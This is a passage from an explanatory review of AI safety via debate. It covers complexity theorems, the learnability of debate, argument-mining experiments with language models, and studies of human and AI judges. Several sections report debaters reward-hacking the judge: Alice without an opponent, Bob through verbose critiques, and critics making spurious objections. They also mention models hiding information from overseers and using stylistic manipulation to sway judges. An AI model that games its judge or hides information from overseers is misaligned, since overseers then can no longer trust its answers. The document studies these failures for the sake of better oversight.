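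The main theorem is that debates in which the judge reads O(log n) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the input. The PSPACE theorem gives a debate with a polynomial-time judge. To reduce how much the judge reads, Alice ends the debate by writing out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob points to one faulty gate. Conversely, a judge that reads O(log n) bits can reach only polynomially many places in the transcript. The debate can therefore drop the rounds the judge never reads, and a polynomial-size lookup table can serve as the hint and replace the judge.

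Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for an input of a million bits, the verifier needs "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. That is too strong, because 20 is the lower bound, log₂ of a million. Their upper bound is still small, but it grows with the complexity of the problem, from 43 bits for a circuit with n² gates to about 200 for one with n¹⁰.

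It is unclear whether the lower bound can be raised much. A proof that some problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that the problem needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5n gates, so this seemingly modest result about debate would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

The debaters may have to do a lot of work even when the verifier reads few bits. In the circuit example, Alice writes a million bits and Bob checks all of them so that the verifier can read only 23. For a PSPACE-complete problem, both debaters must first perfectly play a game that no known method can solve in polynomial time. The model also rules out obfuscated arguments by assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power and so always finds the faulty gate.

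A bit is also not a good measure of human effort. Checking one logic gate takes a moment, but deciding whether a study has a serious flaw could take an afternoon and still yield one bit. The model has no oracle for human judgment, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list adding one, along with limits on the debaters' computing power, as an open problem.

### Can the debaters learn to play this way?

All the theorems so far are about which strategies exist. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that this is the wrong thing to measure if debate is a way of training AI systems, because training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists. They also doubt that computing power will set advanced AI apart. No physically possible computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP-complete problems, let alone PSPACE-complete ones. When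 an AI system seems to do so, it has probably learned something about which cases occur in the world. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

They model training as a sequence of rounds. In each round the debaters see a new question, one of them proposes an answer, they debate, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know in advance how the judge responds to arguments, only that the judge belongs to a known class. They never see the correct answers. The measure of success is the total number of wrong answers they propose.

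One example shows how the usual reward for winning can fail. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and the proposer offers one of two kinds of evidence. If the evidence is conclusive, the judge gives the correct verdict whatever the opponent says. With the other kind, the judge adopts whichever answer the opponent names. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random kind of evidence, and changes them only after a loss.

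Suppose the opponent tries to minimise its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the proposer is always right and always has conclusive evidence, so every strategy loses every round. By this standard all strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with the proposer. If the opponent always agrees, there is a one in four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak evidence, wins every round and never improves. The expected number of wrong answers over T rounds is therefore at least T/4.

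The solution is to score the opponent by regret, here meaning the losses it could have avoided. An opponent that minimises regret always contradicts the proposer, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5, however long training lasts. Lechner and colleagues prove that the number of wrong answers never exceeds the two debaters' total regret.

Even with this scoring, rivalry can be worse than cooperation. In another example, the debaters know the correct answer to every question but one, while the evidence needed to prove the answer changes unpredictably between questions. Debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret can still propose wrong answers in half of the rounds, whereas debaters who work together to learn the truth make at most one mistake. For cooperative debaters who don't randomise, Lechner and colleagues define a "debate learning dimension", which equals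 the smallest number of mistakes they can guarantee not to exceed. It is the depth of a tree of possible training histories, where depth counts the mistakes an unhelpful environment can force.

The cooperation result concerns how fast debaters learn, and it assumes that both want the right answer. Debate was proposed for cases in which developers can't assume this, so the result gives little reason to drop the opponent from a safety protocol.

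The results on unreliable judges are more worrying. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each round, k false labels cause roughly k mistakes plus some smaller terms. In debate with learning dimension d, k misjudged rounds can force a number of mistakes proportional to kd. With d = 10 and 100 misjudged rounds, this is on the order of 1,000 wrong answers, compared with a few hundred at most in ordinary learning if the constants are small. However, a randomised strategy can keep the expected number of mistakes below 16kd.

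The criticism applies most directly to the PSPACE theorem and to debate query complexity, which both assume debaters with unlimited computation. The doubly-efficient and later protocols already limit the honest debater's computation, and in Li and colleagues' protocol Bob's strategy requires no learning. Alice still has to learn how to split claims robustly and what the judge will say about each one. None of the three protocols has a proof that training will teach her this.

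### What a safety case would take from these results

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving published a sketch of a safety case based on debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as combining theoretical and empirical evidence. The theorems are needed for one step in such an argument, which is to infer from a system's success in debates that its answers are correct.

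Prover-estimator debate lets developers monitor this step through Alice's rewards. If she can't produce stable arguments that she can defend, her average reward falls below a known threshold, so developers could tell that training had failed. This check works only if Bob plays well, and developers would need separate evidence of that, because Alice could earn a high reward with false answers against a poorly trained Bob.

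Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the sketch still has many gaps, including that people may make the same mistake systematically and that a debater may hide information in the sub-claims it chooses. No choice of ρ or ε would fix either problem. Systematic mistakes are especially serious for a protocol that relies on majority votes, because 99 judgments that share one bias are no more reliable than a single one.

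## Experiments on recovering argument graphs from transcripts

The algorithms for fixed graphs take an argument graph as input, but an AI debate produces only text. Researchers in argument mining, a branch of natural language processing, build programs that extract arguments from a text and identify which ones attack or support others. Most of these programs now rely on large language models.

### Four steps from text to graph

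*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that covers every step from text to argument graph. One example is a short argument that a teacher will have to pass all students, because students who fail would drop out and the college's board does not want to lose their fees.

1. *Splitting.* A language model lists the statements that contribute to the argument and drops the rest. It can also merge statements that make the same point and replace pronouns, so that each statement makes sense alone.
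2. *Finding pairs.* The model picks the main conclusion, then the statements that bear directly on it, then the statements that bear on those, and so on.
3. *Labelling.* The model marks each link as support or attack. It can also mark an attack as an undercut, which accepts a premise but denies that the conclusion follows. If someone argues that it rained because the lawn is wet, "the sprinkler ran overnight" is an undercut.
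4. *Restoring unstated premises.* In the example, the model added that the board will act to keep these students from failing, and that the teacher has to do what the board demands. An opponent who thinks that teachers at this college grade as they like needs the second premise in the graph in order to attack it.

### How accurate the steps are

Most of the scores below are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a program's answers that match the human annotators' answers, and recall is the share of the annotators' answers that the program finds.

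A human checker compared the pipeline's output for 42 short textbook arguments with the book's diagrams, ignoring small differences in wording. The F1 score for splitting was 75.7 out of 100, and the pipeline found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. On two standard collections, student essays and abstracts of medical trials, a statement counts as correct only if it matches the annotators' version exactly. The table compares the pipeline with an older system by Morio and colleagues (2022), which was trained on annotated texts to do the whole task.

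| F1 score | Full pipeline | Pipeline given the correct statements | Older trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, splitting | 33.0 | – | 85.2 |
| Essays, finding pairs | 0.4 | 22.9 | 55.7 |
| Abstracts, splitting | 59.7 | – | 70.9 |
| Abstracts, finding pairs | 20.8 | 51.5 | 39.7 |

A link is wrong if either of its ends is wrong, so errors in splitting the text into statements carry over to later steps. The 0.4 figure exaggerates the problem, because one extra word at the edge of a statement is enough for a link to be counted as wrong. AI debate can avoid part of this problem by requiring debaters to make short, numbered claims, but finding the right pairs of claims in a long text would still be hard.

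Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, used the same collection of essays but made the task easier by supplying the correct statements and considering only pairs within one paragraph. They asked models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family to label each pair as support, attack or no relation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best version scored 0.630 on support and 0.427 on attack. The attack score is a rough estimate because only 42 of the 2,407 test pairs were attacks. Still, it suggests that models would have trouble recovering Dung's graphs, in which every edge is an attack.

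Their method was itself a small debate, in which two models argued for different labels and a third judged. Debating every pair corrected 249 labels and made 236 correct ones wrong. Debating only the 332 pairs on which the first model was unsure corrected 84 labels and made 48 wrong. On pairs where the first model was confident, it was usually right already, and a plausible objection could mislead the judge.

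People also disagree about these labels. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) asked experts on EU politics to label 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament. Kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, and two annotators gave the same label 76.6% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the final labels in 74% of cases. That is close to the experts' agreement with each other, so a better model may not score much higher on this material. A small Llama model that other researchers had trained on eight argument-mining datasets matched 21%, which is worse than guessing among three labels.

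Labelling is easier when every argument has the same target. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if an argument was for or against a given thesis. GPT-5.2 was right 91.9% of the time on one collection and 78.0% on another, where the answer could also be "no argument" and the annotators' kappa was 0.723. The models had trouble with implicit criticism and complex arguments. These labels are enough to sort a transcript into two sides, but they don't show which objection answers which claim.

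Two annotators rated the unstated premises that the pipeline added to the textbook arguments at 2.86 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3, and gave identical ratings 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the texts average only about 330 characters and the annotators were judging premises that the model had already proposed. They would probably have agreed much less if they had each written down the missing premises themselves.

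### Ranking arguments without seeing the graph

Sanayei and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a debate's structure without being given it. They removed all the links from the annotated debates in DebatePedia and *Twelve Angry Men* and presented the arguments as a numbered list in their original order. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) then ranked the arguments from strongest to weakest, and the researchers compared these rankings with those QuAD produced from the full graph. They tried six kinds of instructions and ran each model three times. In the three step-by-step versions, the models also had to write out the links.

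The table gives averages over the models. A rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A recovered link counts only if its two arguments, its direction and its label are all right.

| Instructions | DebatePedia: ranking | *Twelve Angry Men*: ranking | DebatePedia: links (F1) | *Twelve Angry Men*: links (F1) |
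|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.11 | 0.11 | – | – |
| One example | 0.26 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Three examples | 0.29 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Step by step, no example | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Step by step, one example | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Step by step, three examples | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The models did worse on longer debates. With the best instructions, the ranking correlation was 0.43 for the third act of the play, which has 11 arguments, but 0.33 and 0.28 for the first two acts, which have 39 and 33. The models also relied on the order of the conversation. When the researchers rearranged the arguments in ways compatible with the links, Llama 3 70B's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. With the plain request, the models ranked short arguments much better than most longer ones, but step-by-step instructions with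 three examples removed nearly all of the difference.

These correlations are hard to interpret as a measure of judging ability. Every base weight was 0.5, so an argument that nothing attacks or supports keeps that score, however good or bad it is. Half of the eight arguments in the earlier breath-test debate tie at 0.5. A model that must list arguments one by one has to put these in some order, so even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.93 on that debate if tied arguments share a rank. A model that can detect that an argument is false will also rank it lower than QuAD does, perhaps correctly.

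The link scores also need a baseline. In the breath-test debate, four of the seven links point to the opening claim, so a program that linked everything to that claim would get more than half of the targets right without analyzing the text.

Sanayei and colleagues also tried DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025. It matched the best of the four models on the play but did worse than all of them on DebatePedia, and it often broke the required output format. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, which might do considerably better. Any repeat should check for memorisation, since the play is famous and the debates have been online for years.

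### Every annotated debate is a tree

Each of these graphs is either a single tree or a group of separate trees, so the number of arguments minus the number of links equals the number of trees. According to the appendix to the same study, the 22 DebatePedia debates have 282 arguments and 260 links, a difference of 22, and the three acts of the play have 83 arguments and 80 links, a difference of 3. Each graph is therefore a single tree. The same is true of the 19 debates used for testing, which have 242 arguments and 223 links.

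The shape of these graphs depends a lot on how the annotators worked, so other debates may not share it. If they all did, the hardness results for fixed graphs would hardly matter. Cabrio and Villata (2014), in *Towards a Benchmark of Natural Language Arguments*, built the collection by pairing each opinion with the main issue or with an earlier argument that it answered. They first kept only pairs in which one statement implied the other (support) or contradicted it (attack). Later they annotated mostly the same topics again and allowed weaker links. For example, "chewing coca is bad for your health" attacks "chewing coca gives you energy", although both can be true.

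| Topic | First version: arguments, links | Extended version: arguments, links |
|---|---|---|
| China's one-child policy | 11, 10 | 11, 14 |
| Random breath tests | 8, 7 | 11, 14 |
| Coca as a narcotic | 15, 14 | 17, 22 |
| Violent games | 16, 15 | 17, 23 |
| Vegetarianism | 7, 6 | 14, 13 |

A tree has one link fewer than it has arguments. In the extended version, 18 of the 19 topics, all except vegetarianism, have at least as many links as arguments, so their graphs cannot be trees.

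The models' behaviour supports the same conclusion. When GPT-4o worked step by step on DebatePedia without an example, it found 75% of the annotators' links, but only 36% of the links it proposed were correct, so it proposed about twice as many as the annotators had. With one example, both figures were 74%. Since the share of the annotators' links it found barely changed, the example seems to have taught the model to give each argument a single target.

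Arguments on Kialo, a debating website, form trees because users post each new claim as a pro or con under an existing one. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) notes that the student essays have links only within paragraphs, so it instead uses a collection of very short texts whose annotators linked arguments across the whole document.

Without such conventions, the graph can become very dense. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), a language model assessed every possible link in a set of debates and labelled 45.60% as attacks and 34.72% as supports, or about 80% in total. A tree of 13 arguments links only 12 of the 78 possible pairs, or 15%. A graph of 13 arguments with 80% of the pairs linked has a treewidth of at least 7.

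In the same experiment, 7.17% of the attacks were between arguments by the same author, compared with 17.75% under a simpler prompting method. Some of these authors may have contradicted themselves, but the paper gives clear examples of mislabelling. A two-sided debate is guaranteed to be easy to evaluate only if no argument attacks another from the same side, so a handful of such errors would remove the guarantee.

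The most important convention for complexity is probably that arguments may answer only earlier ones. Cabrio and Villata follow it. Cunningham and colleagues also follow it for their transcripts, but they let one argument answer several others. The convention rules out cycles, and therefore the hard cases, even when the graph is not a tree. It also means that Bob wins the holiday debate, because Bali comes after Alaska and so Alaska can't attack it back.

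### How one missed attack changes the verdict

Suppose a program reads the one-way version of that debate and finds every attack except the one from the expedited service (d) to the passport objection (c).

| Argument | Correct graph | Attack from d to c missing | QuAD score, correct | QuAD score, attack missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d, expedited service | accepted | accepted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c, passport objection | defeated | accepted | 0.25 | 0.5 |
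| b, Bali | accepted | defeated | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| a, Alaska | defeated | accepted | 0.3125 | 0.375 |

Omitting the attack flips every verdict below it, and Alice wins instead of Bob. With QuAD, the error halves at each step, from 0.25 to 0.125 to 0.0625, but still changes the winner.

Suppose a program finds each attack with 75% probability, independently of the others, and never reports one that isn't there. It gets the verdict on Alaska right about 61% of the time. In a chain of ten statements, its verdict on the first statement is right only 46% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Further errors don't reliably cancel out, because the verdict depends on the missed attack closest to the first statement.

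Wide graphs are less sensitive to missed attacks. If three unanswered objections defeat a claim, a program can miss two of them and still reach the right verdict. But wide graphs are more exposed to false attacks, since a single one that nobody answers is enough to defeat a claim. This may help explain a result on European Parliament debates. Cunningham and colleagues built graphs of two debates and of summaries of them, then checked which provisions of the resolutions belonged to a preferred extension, using a version of the semantics adapted to include support. They found that none of the provisions did. A rule that rejects every proposal can't pick a winner, and the researchers suggest that weighted scores may suit this task better.

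Weighted scores still depend on which attacks the graph includes. One provision, which called for the Better Regulation programme to continue, scored 0.47 in the graph of the full debate, slightly below the neutral 0.5. In the graph of a summary by Claude Haiku it scored 0.89, because the summary kept three supporting arguments and only one of the attacks. A summary by the larger Claude Sonnet kept six attacks, and the score was 0.54. Across both debates, the summaries preserved whether a provision had net support, net opposition or neither in only 19% to 53% of cases. A summary of a long AI debate could mislead a judge in the same way, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

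### Models that write the graph themselves

One way to avoid mining errors is to have the model produce the graph in the first place. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, do this for deciding whether a claim is true:

1. The model writes arguments for and against the claim, and if required, arguments for and against each of those. The result is always a tree, whose width and depth the user can set.
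2. The model gives each argument a base weight.
3. An ordinary program computes the claim's final score with DF-QuAD, the variant of QuAD without jumps. A score above 0.5 means "true".

DF-QuAD combines the scores of an argument's attackers into a single number, 1 − the product of (1 − σ(y)), where σ(y) is the score of attacker y, and does the same for its supporters. If support is stronger by an amount s, the argument's score rises from its base weight θ to θ + (1 − θ)s. If attack is stronger by s, the score falls to θ − θs.

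In their example, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument, that his works were once controversial, has a weight of 0.85. The attacking argument, that precise historical records are lacking, has a weight of 0.70. The claim's final score is 0.75.

The clearest benefit is that nobody has to guess how the arguments are linked. A fixed calculation also produces the score from the graph, so the graph explains the score, whereas a model's written reasoning may have little to do with its answer. A user can challenge the result by changing a weight or adding an argument. For example, a historian who thinks the records are good enough could lower the attack's weight to 0.20, which would raise the claim's score to about 0.90. Freedman and colleagues tested the method on claims adapted from three sets of questions, including medical exam questions, and reported accuracy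 comparable to asking the model directly or having it reason step by step.

The graph shows how the score was calculated, but not why the model produced these arguments and weights. In the Kepler example, support exceeds attack by only 0.15. For DF-QuAD to give 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so most of the final score came from that starting value.

The method also has one model write both sides, so if the model leaves out the decisive objection, there is no opponent to raise it. AI debate has an opponent, and it could also give the judge a graph without any mining by requiring debaters to say which earlier statement each new one attacks. But debaters who want to win would have a reason to declare attacks that don't work, so the judge would have to check each one.

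## Experiments on whether judges' verdicts follow the arguments

A semantics gives the same verdict for the same graph, however the debaters phrased their statements. People and language models read text, so wording, order and prior beliefs can affect their verdicts. The proofs about protocols assume that the judge answers small questions reliably, that the debaters play well, and that the honest debater can split a claim into parts that withstand scrutiny. Most experiments so far concern the assumption about the judge.

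### Same case, different style

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tried to change the style of an argument while keeping its content. They generated debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One language model accused the culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and each spoke three times. A content plan set out what each turn should argue and which evidence it should use, and a separate style plan governed the wording. The researchers then rewrote one side's later turns to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgment: anchoring on early information, favouring longer answers, overlooking fallacies, or trusting jargon. There were 64 manipulated debates and 4 plain ones. Each of 369 participants read one debate and said which suspect they thought was guilty.

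The manipulations moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half the votes would win about 59% of them. The manipulations helped the false accusation as well as the true one.

If verdicts depended only on the argument graph, a change of style would not affect them. Random mistakes by judges would not explain the result either, because they would not consistently favour the manipulated side. But two of the four manipulations also changed the content plan. The longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason, and anchoring moved earlier information to a different place. A fallacy such as a straw man may also change which attacks are sound. Jargon is the cleanest test, but its estimated effect of 7.2 points (−3.9 to 17.8) could be due to chance, and none of the other three effects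 was significant by itself either.

Weighted graphs could account for the result by letting style affect an argument's base weight, but debaters could then use style to manipulate the score. In the QuAD version of the holiday debate, Bali wins only if the reply about expedited passports has a base weight above one third. If confident jargon raised that weight from 0.30 to 0.38, Bob would win without making a new argument.

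Two features of the design make the effect hard to generalise. First, the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. An arbitrary change of style would probably have less effect, although training also selects for whatever sways the judge. Second, they left the opponent's turns unchanged from the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or explain the jargon. Doing so might have reduced the effect, because the 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it only 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

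Speaking order also seemed to matter. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the innocent suspect's accuser did, so the first speaker won most of the votes in both cases. This is the opposite of the last-word rule in a chain of attacks. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and four stories are too few to rule out a coincidence. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was only about 52%.

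This experiment tests how reliably the judge decides a whole case. It does not test best play, because the debaters followed prompts and were not trained to win, and it does not test decomposition, because nobody split the case into smaller questions.

### Same debate, different beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for their answers before and after the debate. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, writing simultaneously in each round and using at most 100 words per turn. The researchers prepared every debate in both orders. The five human experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom began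 with a false belief about the general topic. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which studied judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) before the debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it (p = 0.028). In a consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. About half of the gain from debate only brought accuracy up to chance, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The study therefore gives better evidence that debate changed minds in the right direction than that it made people reliable.

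Combining people's answers helped more. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

The AI judges started from a very different position.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
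| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

The table compares judges who mostly couldn't answer the questions before the debate with judges who mostly could, so the difference isn't only between humans and machines, as the paper's title suggests. A model that is already right 93% of the time has little room to improve. Gemma's result is more troubling, because this small model could answer many of the questions correctly on its own, and reading the debate led it to get them wrong.

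The researchers planted a true or false belief about the topic in the AI judges' instructions. After reading the same set of debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 93.4% of the time with the true belief and 8.1% with the false one. Before the debates, the figures were 91.4% and 13.1%, so debate slightly strengthened both beliefs. If the verdicts had been computed from the transcripts alone, they could not have differed like this. An argument graph would need to include the judge's beliefs as extra arguments or base weights, and here they would outweigh almost everything the debaters said. Some of the effect may come from the model following an instruction to hold the belief. Debate did help Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy with a planted false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

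Discussion among AI judges can change their verdicts, which matters for protocols that poll several raters. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Even without that requirement, judges in the minority after the debate switched sides 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because judges can sway one another, a poll that assumes independent answers should collect the votes before the raters talk.

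As in the detective study, the judge had to decide the whole question, and the debaters had not been trained for the game. According to the newspaper El Cronista, the researchers acknowledge two further limitations. The questions were difficult mainly because they required specialist knowledge, not several steps of reasoning, and no outside experts checked the statements.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

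Developers would like AI judges to replace people in most training debates, and doubly-efficient debate requires the debaters to predict human judgments. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 debate speeches. Fifteen people had scored each speech from 1 to 5 on how good an opening speech it was for its side.

Some models agreed with individual raters as closely as the raters agreed with one another, while models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse. Strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. For speeches written by GPT-2, an early language model, Qwen-72B's average score was about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. The lower scores would matter in a protocol where Alice has to state what share of raters would accept a step, because that share can't be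 worked out from a correct ranking.

The benchmark tests whether models can predict human ratings, but it does not test whether the models or the human raters recognise the truth. Each speech stands alone, with no opponent to answer. Five strong AI judges also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of human expert debaters. The GPT-4.1 speeches have no human ratings, so it is unclear whether they are better or just suit AI judges.

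### Does a critic help a weaker judge?

The early experiments, in 2023 and 2024, gave mixed results. Debate often helped judges who could not see a text that the debaters had read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as judges. When nothing was hidden from these judges, debate did not consistently beat having them answer directly.

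In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that would explain when debate helps. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline, consultancy, omitted the critic. The main measure, macro-F1, averages the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers also examined transcripts with correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution itself.

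| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checks: consultancy | Judge checks: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
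| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Because neither condition held in the failures, and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show which condition matters more. A commenter on the online post *When does debate help a weak judge* added that each debater and judge came from the same model family, so they might miss the same errors. The person who replied agreed that this was likely and promised to test debaters and judges from different families.

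Where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. In an argument graph, a successful rebuttal can reverse the result, as the expedited passport service does in the holiday debate. Perhaps few rebuttals here were sound, or perhaps the judges checked the solutions themselves and relied little on the rest of the exchange. In the second case, their verdicts followed the facts more than the structure of the dispute, which is good for accuracy but requires questions that the judge can partly check alone.

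This study comes closer than the previous ones to testing whether an opponent can find a flaw. It still uses untrained debaters, and the critic assesses the whole solution without splitting it into claims.

### What debaters learn when they train

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob criticised her solution. The judge, a smaller frozen model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Apart from penalties for length and format, Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. For comparison, Alice was also trained against the same judge without Bob.

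Training without Bob soon led to reward hacking, in which Alice's reward rose while her answers got worse. With Bob, the judge remained accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when an automatic checker supplied the correct verdict. Developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training, so avoiding the later decline may matter more than the small gain at the peak.

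Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers stopped this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, though they note that a short limit may also prevent a good explanation. Bob discovered verbosity through training, whereas the debaters in the detective study were instructed to use it. Kenton and colleagues think that players will probably hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

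In a related 2026 study, Wells and colleagues found that training improved the solver's accuracy but taught the critic to make spurious objections that fooled the judge. In another study that year, Gould and colleagues imitated training by selecting the best of several outputs. They found that a critic helped but that optimising the critic added little.

Of the experiments here, the Gemini study comes closest to testing optimal play. It shows that training can produce useful opponents, but nobody knows how close to optimal they were. With a still weaker judge, hacking came faster, but giving Alice an extra turn to rebut Bob compensated. Rebuttals may therefore matter in training even if they rarely change a verdict between untrained models. The study did not test human judges or honest decomposition.

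### Letting the debaters change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let debaters concede, whereas Irving and colleagues required them to stick to their answers. Two strong models that disagreed on an expert-level question looked for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended. Each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five turns, a weaker judge read the exchange and answered the question.

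On each of the 620 questions, exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% after ordinary debate, 57.0% after reading two independent cases, and 62.1% after the collaborative exchange. Debate therefore helped the judges less than two cases written without any interaction. Collaboration beat debate by 21.3 percentage points with one pair of experts but by only 4.3 with the other, and the advantage disappeared with stronger judges.

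Very little of this improvement came from the judge. In the 607 exchanges that ended in agreement, GPT-4o-mini adopted the shared answer 605 times, whether or not it was correct. The experts failed to agree in only 12 cases, so the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether a weak judge can settle an isolated crux. The better expert in each pair averaged 64.6% before any discussion, slightly more than the judges achieved after it.

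The search for a crux resembles the honest decomposition that the proofs require, but Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and are not adversarial. Two dishonest models could agree on a false answer. The study is useful evidence about cooperative experts, but it does not address dishonest ones, which are the problem that the opponent in AI debate is supposed to solve.

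### Tested protocols and proved protocols

A defender of debate can point out that nearly all these experiments use free-form debate, while the guarantees apply to protocols with much stricter rules.

| Format | Who narrows the dispute | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues; Carro and colleagues | nobody | the whole question |
| Elasky and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues | a critic, who objects to the solution | whether the whole solution or its final answer is correct |
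| Jiang and colleagues | both experts, together | usually whether to accept a shared answer |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Bob, who names a faulty step | that step |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice, who picks a sub-claim | one small claim at the end |
| Debate with fractional block sensitivity | Bob, who samples a sub-claim | one small claim at the end |

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs any of the last three protocols in full. Elasky and colleagues distinguish their format from doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires debaters to state and dispute probabilities for sub-claims, and none of the formats tested above includes this step. The results therefore don't refute the theorems, and the word "compromised" in the title of the detective study is too strong if it is meant to cover these protocols.

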